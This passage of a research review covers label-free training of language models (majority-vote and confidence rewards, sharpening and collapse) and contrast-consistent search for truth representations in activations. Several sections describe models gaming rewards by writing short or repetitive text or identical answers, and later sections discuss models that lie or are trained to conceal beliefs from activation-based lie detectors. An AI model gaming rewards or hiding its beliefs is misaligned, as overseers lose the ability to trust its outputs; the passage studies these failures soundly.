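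Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Accuracy before and after (%) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
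| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | Not reported |

The gains on GPQA were small, perhaps because wrong answers are more likely to match when a question offers only a few choices. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues gave it the correct answers to the same questions.

Some models also became more accurate than their original majority votes. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers were eventually, on average, more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its original majority vote. At least some questions' pseudo-labels must therefore have changed during training.

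Zuo and colleagues suggest that training works partly because a wrong pseudo-label still produces many correct rewards. At first, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and of ten solutions, two answer 3 and the other eight each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 3, so two solutions get a reward they don't deserve, and the other eight correctly get nothing. But of the ten, training makes only the two that answer 3 more likely. The high accuracy of the rewards therefore doesn't explain how the model learns to answer 7.

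### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward a model for being confident, without comparing its answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue these methods. The simplest uses the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Others reward low entropy, averaged over the tokens. A third measure, *self-certainty*, is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and a uniform distribution:

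$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{w}\frac{1}{V}\ln\frac{1/V}{\pi_t(w)}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the solution, *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\pi_t(w)$ is the probability of token *w* at position *t*. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08, while 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.05.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects published results for Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on two mathematics tests from 59.5% to 81.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 79.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 56.2% to 60.0% with Intuitor and to 60.4% with correct answers. Across six models, Intuitor's gain was between 76% and 111% of the gain from training with correct answers.

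Models can also increase these rewards without becoming more accurate. Ten tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.35, while five have 0.59, so a reward for the probability of the whole solution favours short solutions. When He and colleagues trained a model with this reward, its answers became too brief. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short solutions, but a model can then lower its average entropy by repeating predictable text, as models trained on entropy did. Self-certainty and majority voting kept working longest in the comparison.

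### Gains from meaningless rewards

A higher score doesn't always mean that a model has become better at mathematics. In the Intuitor results, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 4.6% to 62.1%. It was probably much better at mathematics at the start than 4.6% suggests, but had trouble presenting its answers in the form the test required. Wilson and colleagues saw something similar in a run with correct answers. During the first eight training steps, the share of solutions from which their program could extract an answer rose from 67% to 84%, while the share of questions with a correct majority stayed at about 34%.

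*Spurious rewards*, which have no connection with correctness, are a more serious problem for interpreting these gains. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that such rewards improve some models, including Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing the limits of their own work. The result is surprising because a reward decided by a coin toss, for example, is as likely to favour a wrong solution as a right one, so its effects should cancel out on average. The gains could also come from contamination, which means that a model saw the test questions during earlier training.

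Many of the most impressive results for majority-vote rewards come from Qwen models. To show that the votes cause these results, researchers need to compare them with a meaningless reward on the same model. Zuo and colleagues also found gains for Llama and Mistral models, which suggests that the method can help other models too, but most of those gains were smaller.

### Sharpening

Votes and confidence rewards both favour answers the model already gives a high probability. Audrey Huang and colleagues named this process *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They suggest that models have "hidden knowledge", meaning that a model's most certain responses tend to be its best but take a lot of computation to find. Training can do that computation in advance, so the model produces such responses directly.

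He and colleagues calculate what this does to a single question. In each round, training balances the reward against the cost of moving away from the current model, and a number β sets the weight of that cost. The best compromise multiplies the probability of every solution that agrees with the vote by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability *p*, it now has

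$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose that β = 1, and that the majority answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.40.

| | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one round | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After three rounds | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The correct answer was a close second, but nothing in the procedure lets it recover. If it had started with 0.40 instead, it would have risen to 0.93 in the same way. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular false answer gains votes each round, and tries to break it by checking answers with outside tools.

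He and colleagues' theorem assumes that the vote always picks the same answer as it did at the start and that every update makes this answer more likely. It concludes that the answer's probability approaches 1, while the remaining probability is multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or 0.37 for β = 1. The solutions that lead to the winning answer keep their relative probabilities. The rate applies to the complete update in the formula, but each step of real training moves only part of the way. The conclusion also requires that the steps not become too small, because the probability could otherwise keep rising but level off below 1.

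If the vote never changed, training could at best make a model's single answers as accurate as its original vote. Zuo and colleagues' models did better than that, so the vote must have changed for some of their questions.

### From early gains to collapse

To see what happens over a longer period, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on other competition problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as a reward based on correct answers. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This decline occurred in nearly every setting they tried as they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the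 problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained it on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or on 919 older AIME problems, its best scores on other competitions matched those of a model trained with correct answers. When they trained it on DAPO, its scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving. After the collapse, it wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Such a model earns the highest possible reward because its answers always agree.

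One remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point using correct answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems. Another remedy, which requires no correct answers, is to train only on the one-third of problems where the original vote was most decisive. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the selected problems.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding low entropy. On 22 problems, the model became more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. This is close to what the sharpening formula predicts.

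But training on one problem can affect the answers to others. When He and colleagues trained the model on problems where the highest-scoring solution was usually wrong, it became more confident in those mistakes but started answering two other problems correctly. The model had corrected itself on the same two problems earlier, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

The number of training problems strongly affected whether training collapsed. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. In another experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the original vote was almost always wrong. The model settled on the wrong answers to those problems,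 but its scores on two other tests improved.

How quickly a model collapses also depends on its earlier training. On the DAPO problems, the accuracy of the rewards fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a related model already fine-tuned on reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version of it collapsed later.

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training with correct answers. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more. Measuring the time to collapse requires an answer key, because they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the reward falls below 1%. They nevertheless describe the test as needing no correct answers.

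### Why a wrong label barely moves its own problem

The sharpening formula treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong labels therefore do much less harm than the formula suggests. In each training step, the program calculates an adjustment to the parameters for every question in a batch, then applies the sum of those adjustments.

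In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in two Qwen3 models' answers to that question. For a Llama model, in batches of 64, the share was 0.83%. A question's own adjustment affects the answers to it more than another question's adjustment does, but less than twice as much, so the rest of the batch has a much larger combined effect.

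In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions that Wilson and colleagues analysed. They calculated that the combined update would still make correct solutions more likely on 82% of those 76. Nearly all the help came from other questions in the batch. Presumably, habits such as checking each step and finishing the solution help with many problems, whereas a particular wrong answer applies to only one.

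This also explains how a model can become more accurate than its original majority vote. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, which they kept out of training. The original model's vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the trained model's vote was right on 13 of those 66, nearly 20%. Drawing new samples from the original model would have corrected only about 7%.

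### Why scattered errors cancel

We can think of each adjustment as an arrow that shows which way to move the parameters and how far. Arrows that have some direction in common add up much faster than arrows that point in random directions. If *B* arrows each have length 1, and the average cosine of the angle between two of them is ρ, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\,\rho\bigr)}$$

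The length is √*B* when ρ is zero, so adding up a hundred times as many arrows makes the sum only ten times as long. If ρ is even slightly positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to *B*.

Suppose that the adjustments based on correct answers have an average cosine of 0.02 and that 39% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Each wrong label adds an error of length 1 at a right angle to the correct update.

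| | 256 questions | 25,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the correct update | 39.5 | 3,624 |
| Total error if the errors are scattered | 10.0 | 100 |
| Total error if the errors also have a cosine of 0.02 | 17.3 | 1,418 |

In the larger batch, scattered errors add up to an update about 3% as long as the correct one, even though 10,000 labels are wrong. Shared errors still add up to an update 39% as long, and increasing the batch size further would make little difference.

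The figure of 0.02 is realistic. Wilson and colleagues measured an average of 0.022 for correct adjustments on questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's vote was right, and 0.0066 where the vote was wrong. For the errors that majority voting introduced, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

They then tested the explanation by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They either reversed randomly chosen rewards or reversed the same proportion by a rule, rewarding the shortest wrong solutions and withholding the reward from the longest correct ones. The table gives the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, after a correction for the limited number of questions. This correction can push the estimate slightly above 1.

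| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 20% of rewards are reversed at random, a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the average update is 60% as long but points the same way. The shared rule also trains the model to prefer short solutions, in the same way on every question. When the rule reversed about 30% of the rewards, the update moved the model slightly away from correct solutions, even though most of the rewards were still right.

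The majority-vote reward had a cosine of about 1 in all five models tested. The cosine for self-certainty was 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen models once Wilson and colleagues adjusted for solution length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 in the two Llama models. Confidence is a general property of solutions, so errors in a confidence reward are more likely to share a direction.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the model's solutions were all right or all wrong, because rewarding correct answers then produces no update to compare with. The vote can still push the model towards a wrong answer on a question it never gets right. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the sideways part of that batch's update grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the correct update. Many hard questions would therefore add a lot of noise in a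 batch of ordinary size.

### The lead that correct answers keep

Training on majority votes worked less well than training on correct answers, which we might not expect if the updates point the same way. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct answers.

After ten steps, the model trained with correct answers was already ahead on the 134 hardest problems, with a majority-vote accuracy of 59.0% compared with 54.1% for the model trained on votes. Wilson and colleagues ran each method only twice, but the two runs of each method differed by at most one percentage point.

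Larger batches don't seem to solve the problem. With 512 questions per step instead of 256, the model trained on votes was still 3.7 points behind after ten steps, though the margin of error included zero. The gap more likely comes from small errors that accumulate from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct updates. The errors therefore pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but they added up slightly faster than they would by chance.

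It also matters which version of the model votes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues took pseudo-labels from the original model instead of the current one. The two sets of labels were about equally accurate, but the original model's labels produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels from the original model gave comparable results and made training more stable. The findings are compatible if old labels mainly slow training. Fixed labels also prevent the model from earning more reward by changing the majority answer.

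### Collapse through a shared direction

Majority votes work at first because errors are scattered, but this doesn't explain why a model ends up giving the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical model of how that could happen and why it requires many training problems.

Each of *N* questions in this model has two possible answers, which we can call "true" and "false". The learner's leaning on question *i* is the logarithm of the odds it gives to "true":

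$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question *i*, while *v* affects every question and could represent a general tendency to answer "true". The constant λ sets how strong that common effect is. If the learner takes three samples per question and answers "true" with probability *p*, the vote pushes its leaning by an average of

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, as sharpening requires. Over many steps with a learning rate η, the leaning on each question changes at the rate

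$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \times (\text{average of } F \text{ over all questions})$$

The first term is divided by *N* because each question gets only its share of the training, but the second term isn't, because training on any of the questions affects *v*.

If half the questions lean towards "true" and half towards "false", all equally strongly, the average push is zero and *v* doesn't change. But random sampling will move *v* slightly one way, say towards "true". The learner then becomes more confident on questions that lean towards "true", so they push *v* harder, and less confident on those that lean towards "false", so they push it less. The average push becomes positive, which moves *v* further towards "true". This feedback works only while the learner is undecided, with *p* between 0.21 and 0.79, because outside that range greater confidence weakens the push.

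The outcome depends on a race. If the learner makes up its mind about the individual questions quickly enough, they stop responding to the shared tendency. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the tendency has more time to grow. Ding calculates that collapse begins when the number of questions reaches about

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\bigl(F^*/F(a)\bigr)}$$

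where δ is the size of the first random nudge, *a* is the strength of the initial leanings and $F^*$ is the strongest possible push, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations, an effective value of about 2.6 for the numerator fitted well. With λ = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, which means an initial confidence of 62%, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling λ would reduce the threshold to roughly a quarter of that. The batch size matters little, because it affects only the size of the first nudge, and the formula uses the logarithm of that.

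In these simulations, the learner initially preferred the right answer on 80% of the questions. Above the threshold, its accuracy fell to 50% while its reward rose to almost 1.

Ding also trained a small neural network to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the output, so the network could not develop an overall bias towards either answer. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter that could bias the network towards one answer on every input, it collapsed, and did so more often as the parameter's influence increased.

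The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. Predictions based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting where the predicted risk was practically zero, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that training changes how strongly questions affect one another, while the theory assumes this stays fixed.

Ding tried to prevent collapse by rewarding the network for keeping the two answers balanced across questions. The network stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule unrelated to the task. Developers who check only for repeated answers could miss this kind of failure.

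### How far the three accounts fit together

He and colleagues describe training that reinforces whatever a model already prefers, while Wilson and colleagues describe wrong labels that do little harm. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the experiments. When He and colleagues trained on a single problem, the adjustment from that problem made up the whole update, whereas the adjustment from one problem in a batch of 256 has almost no influence.

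The training runs also differed greatly in length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions in total. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted around 1,000 steps and covered nearly 70,000 questions, counting repeats. Wilson and colleagues therefore probably observed only the early phase. They mention that their model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but they didn't investigate what happened next. The number of questions doesn't reliably predict when collapse will come, though. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so their model had seen only 6,400 to 9,600 questions when it peaked on DAPO.

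Ding's theory could connect the early phase with the later one. In the theory, most errors cancel at first, but a small shared tendency survives and grows over many steps. The slight similarity that Wilson and colleagues found between errors from different steps might be an early sign of this tendency. This is only a possibility, because they followed the errors for only nine steps and Ding didn't test a pretrained language model.

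The theory also suggests that scattered errors at the start don't rule out a collapse. In Ding's simulations, random sampling alone could cause one even when most of the initial answers were right. A developer who measured the direction of the first few updates and found nothing wrong would still need to watch for a shared tendency later.

The results for small training sets are easier to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, and He and colleagues' model did settle on wrong answers to 32 problems they had chosen because its votes on them were wrong. But once all of a model's solutions to a problem reach the same answer, that problem no longer affects the parameters. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why training on the 30 AIME 2024 problems didn't cause a collapse, and it fits Ding's race between settling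 and drifting.

Nearly all these experiments used mathematics problems, where models can make many unrelated mistakes. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to fail where the same mistake recurs across many questions, as it does with a widely held misconception. A larger batch wouldn't help, because the errors would grow as fast as the correct part of the update.

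## Searching a network's activations for a representation of truth

Majority votes and self-training start from a model's answers. Another approach instead examines the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as they turn input into output.

The hypothesis is that a model's activations may distinguish true statements from false ones even when its output is false. A model that imitates people may repeat a misconception, and a chatbot rewarded for keeping users engaged may write compelling falsehoods. But representing whether statements are true helps a model predict text, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, so a model may have such a representation regardless of what it writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of programs that play Diplomacy, a game in which lying can help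 a player win. A program might deceive the other players while representing internally that it was lying.

This search can only work if the model can distinguish true statements from false ones and does so when it processes them. A researcher with labels could then train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find the same property without labels.

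### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
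4. Train a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call its outputs for the two versions $p^+$ and $p^-$.

Training chooses the weights that minimise the average, over all questions, of

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises indecision.

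| Output for "Yes" and "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement if there were no confidence term, or 0 if there were no consistency term. The last row has the lowest loss in the table, but it is wrong because cats are mammals.

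To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. In the first row that gives 0.85, which should mean "yes". But if a probe's two outputs add up to 1, reversing all its answers leaves the loss unchanged because of the label-swap symmetry. Burns and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy both ways on the test questions and kept the higher figure, so CCS used one bit of information from the answer key and could never score below 50%.

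They also described a way to settle the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "the church is older than the inn" and "the bridge is older than the mill" in different groups. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works because "and" does not behave the same way if true and false are swapped. The method requires the model to evaluate joint statements correctly, and it would work just as well for a probe that had found what most people believe.

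### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. They compared CCS with the model's direct answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time.

| Accuracy (%) | Asking directly | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
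| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for more than half of the average gain of four percentage points. Still, it was surprising at the time that a method with almost no access to the right answers could produce any gain.

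The probes also transferred to new tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, so it had learned more than which label was common in one dataset.

In the most direct test of the hypothesis, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting absurd answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the model represented the truth internally while imitating the absurd answers. However, UnifiedQA was the only model whose accuracy fell much, and putting *correct* answers in front of the question had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop.

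### Any feature can pass the test

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that truth obeys the negation rule and that few other features in a model are likely to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule excludes nothing. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions the inn, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe report the feature on one version and its opposite on the other, so that $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then

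$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 = \left[h - h\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can do better. The averaged prediction is *h*, so this probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention the inn.

Here each answer can be reversed separately, while the label swap reverses them all at once. All 1,024 ways of filling in the visitor's sheet would pass the test, but only 120 remained when the answers had to fit some order of construction.

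A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If a probe's outputs for one question are 0.9 and 0.2, we can replace them with 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the answer without changing the loss, provided the confidence term treats outputs near 1 the same as outputs near 0. (The original term doesn't, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.)

These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training finds them. A CCS probe can only take a weighted sum of activations, so it can only detect features that such a sum can recover. Which feature it finds depends on which ones the model represents and how prominent they are.

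### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting features of their own. In the main experiments, they trained 50 probes from different random starting points on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

First they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A substantial number of the CCS probes instead distinguished banana prompts from shed prompts with 100% accuracy.

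It isn't obvious how they could, since both versions of a review end in the same word and the loss requires opposite outputs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model may have a separate direction in its activations for a combination of two features. Suppose one direction is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. The two versions of each review then get opposite values, and the inserted word determines which version is high, exactly as with the probe in the theorem.

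A more realistic version of the experiment added a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's stated opinion matched the last word of the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that they had found a representation of what Alice believes. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

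In a third experiment, the task was to name a text's topic. The prompt never gave Alice's opinion of that text, but earlier examples showed that she always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, but the probes did well on other texts. This experiment comes closest to finding a simulated character's view. Its result is also the least certain, because simpler methods applied to the same activations stayed accurate, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models.

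Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording can affect CCS's accuracy. Laurito and colleagues tested statements that included common misconceptions, using a plain prompt and one describing a Professor Smith who is instructed to research each claim carefully and avoid myths. The professor prompt raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral-7B from 66% to 76%. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with both prompts, so the information was equally available under each, and the professor prompt only made it easier to find without labels. A researcher who had no labels would have had no principled way to choose between the prompts.

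### What the contrast pairs contribute

If the negation rule excludes nothing, it doesn't explain why CCS worked as well as it did. One clue is that Burns and colleagues also tested a method with no consistency term, and it was nearly as accurate. They subtracted the activations for the "No" version of each question from those for the "Yes" version, then found the direction along which these differences varied most (the top principal component). Sorting the questions by which side of zero they fell on along this direction gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

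The two methods turn out to reward nearly the same thing. Let *X* and *Y* be the values of some direction on the "Yes" and "No" versions. Both average zero after normalisation, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

Laurito and colleagues explain that the first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. As this would suggest, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

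The method therefore depends much on how the pairs are written, before any training. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes most of what they share, such as the subject, length and style. Normalisation removes the effect of the last word, so the main remaining difference should be which version is true. The pairs don't show which version that is, but they narrow the search to this difference. They no longer do so when the versions also differ in some other way, such as which one matches Alice's opinion.

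### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called *cluster normalisation*. They average the two activations in each pair, group the questions by these averages, and normalise each group separately. The banana prompts form one group and the shed prompts another. Within the banana group, the troublesome direction is high for every "positive" version, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The difference between true and false statements remains, because the group's "positive" versions include both.

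| Accuracy on film reviews, Mistral-7B | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 68% |
| Top principal component with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

This assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the right answer. If the method grouped all the favourable reviews together, every "positive" version in that group would be true, and normalisation would erase the representation of truth that the researcher was looking for. Laurito and colleagues think the assumption holds in practice but say it needs more study. Their fix made almost no difference in the experiment with Professor Smith, which had no planted feature to remove.

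*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in newer models. It distinguishes a model's judgement of an answer from the verdict the model writes. A model that judges an answer correct should write "Yes" when asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" and "No" when asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", though its judgement is the same in both cases. A probe trained on the first question may fail on the second because it has partly learned to predict the word the model is about to write.

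Their method has three steps:

1. Show the model the same question and answer under two different instructions, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The material to be judged hasn't changed, so the difference should come from the instructions.
2. Do this for many inputs and find the few directions that recur. They typically kept about eight, which together form what they call the *expression subspace*.
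3. Remove these directions from the probe. If *w* is the probe's list of weights and the columns of *E* are the recurring directions, the new weights are $w - EE^\top w$.

Suppose a probe gives weights of 3 and 4 to two activations. If changing the instructions affects only the first activation, the corrected weights are 0 and 4. CCS searches for what changes between two versions of a text, whereas this method removes it.

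Each probe's score measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The original probe scored 0.815 on the ordinary question but 0.650 on the negated one, where the corrected probe scored 0.802. The improvement was larger when the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another (0.504 to 0.827) or whether a response is safe (0.480 to 0.891). In these tests, the search for recurring directions did not use the negated form of the question.

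Only the subspace is label-free, though. Jang and colleagues trained the probe itself on correct answers, except in one experiment where they trained it on the model's own answers. In that experiment, when the model's answer to a negated question contradicted its answer to the original, the corrected probe still matched the original answer from the activations for the negated question, with a score of 0.953. This suggests that the activations encoded a stable answer that the model's output sometimes failed to reflect. But a probe trained on a model's answers will reproduce its misconceptions as accurately as its correct beliefs.

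The method assumes that changing the instructions does not change the model's judgement, and that it affects the activations in much the same way for every input. The first assumption is reasonable for a negated question, but would be much less so for an instruction like Professor Smith's, which might lead the model to judge differently. The tests covered only two-way judgements and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

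### Whether a model has beliefs to find

Some objections would remain even if a probe were perfectly accurate. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined the problems of detecting lies in language models in a 2023 paper. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, the pair found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has identified the truth.

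The conceptual problem is what would make a feature a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains why the easiest argument that models have beliefs is too quick. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and whatever knows something also believes it. But carrying information isn't enough for belief, since the tree rings in a mill's beam carry information about the mill's age. Representing something isn't enough either, because different kinds of representation have different standards of correctness. For example, if it stays dry, a belief that it will rain is mistaken but a hope for rain isn't.

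In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like and argue that no single one is enough. Roughly, accuracy means being right about things the model can be expected to know, coherence means obeying the rules of logic, uniformity means working the same way across subjects, and use means influencing what the model does. CCS searches for one kind of coherence, and its success on new datasets is some evidence of uniformity. But a probe could pass both tests by reading a feature that the model never uses.

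Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing its activations and watching the output. When Jang and colleagues added their original probe's direction at a middle layer, each unit multiplied the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 11. Adding random directions had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore influences the network's answer, but it may represent what people would say about the world rather than the world itself.

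Farquhar and colleagues reply to the objection by setting aside the word "belief". They want to access whatever in a model's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions. This seems right for practical purposes, but it doesn't make that cause easier to recognise.

A model's beliefs are hardest to recognise when it has learned to hide them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to conceal their beliefs and checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Among 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, detectors based on activations worked better on the more capable ones, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the trained models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that showed up there. CCS also relies on activations, so it might well fail in the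 same way.

### Direct translators and human simulators

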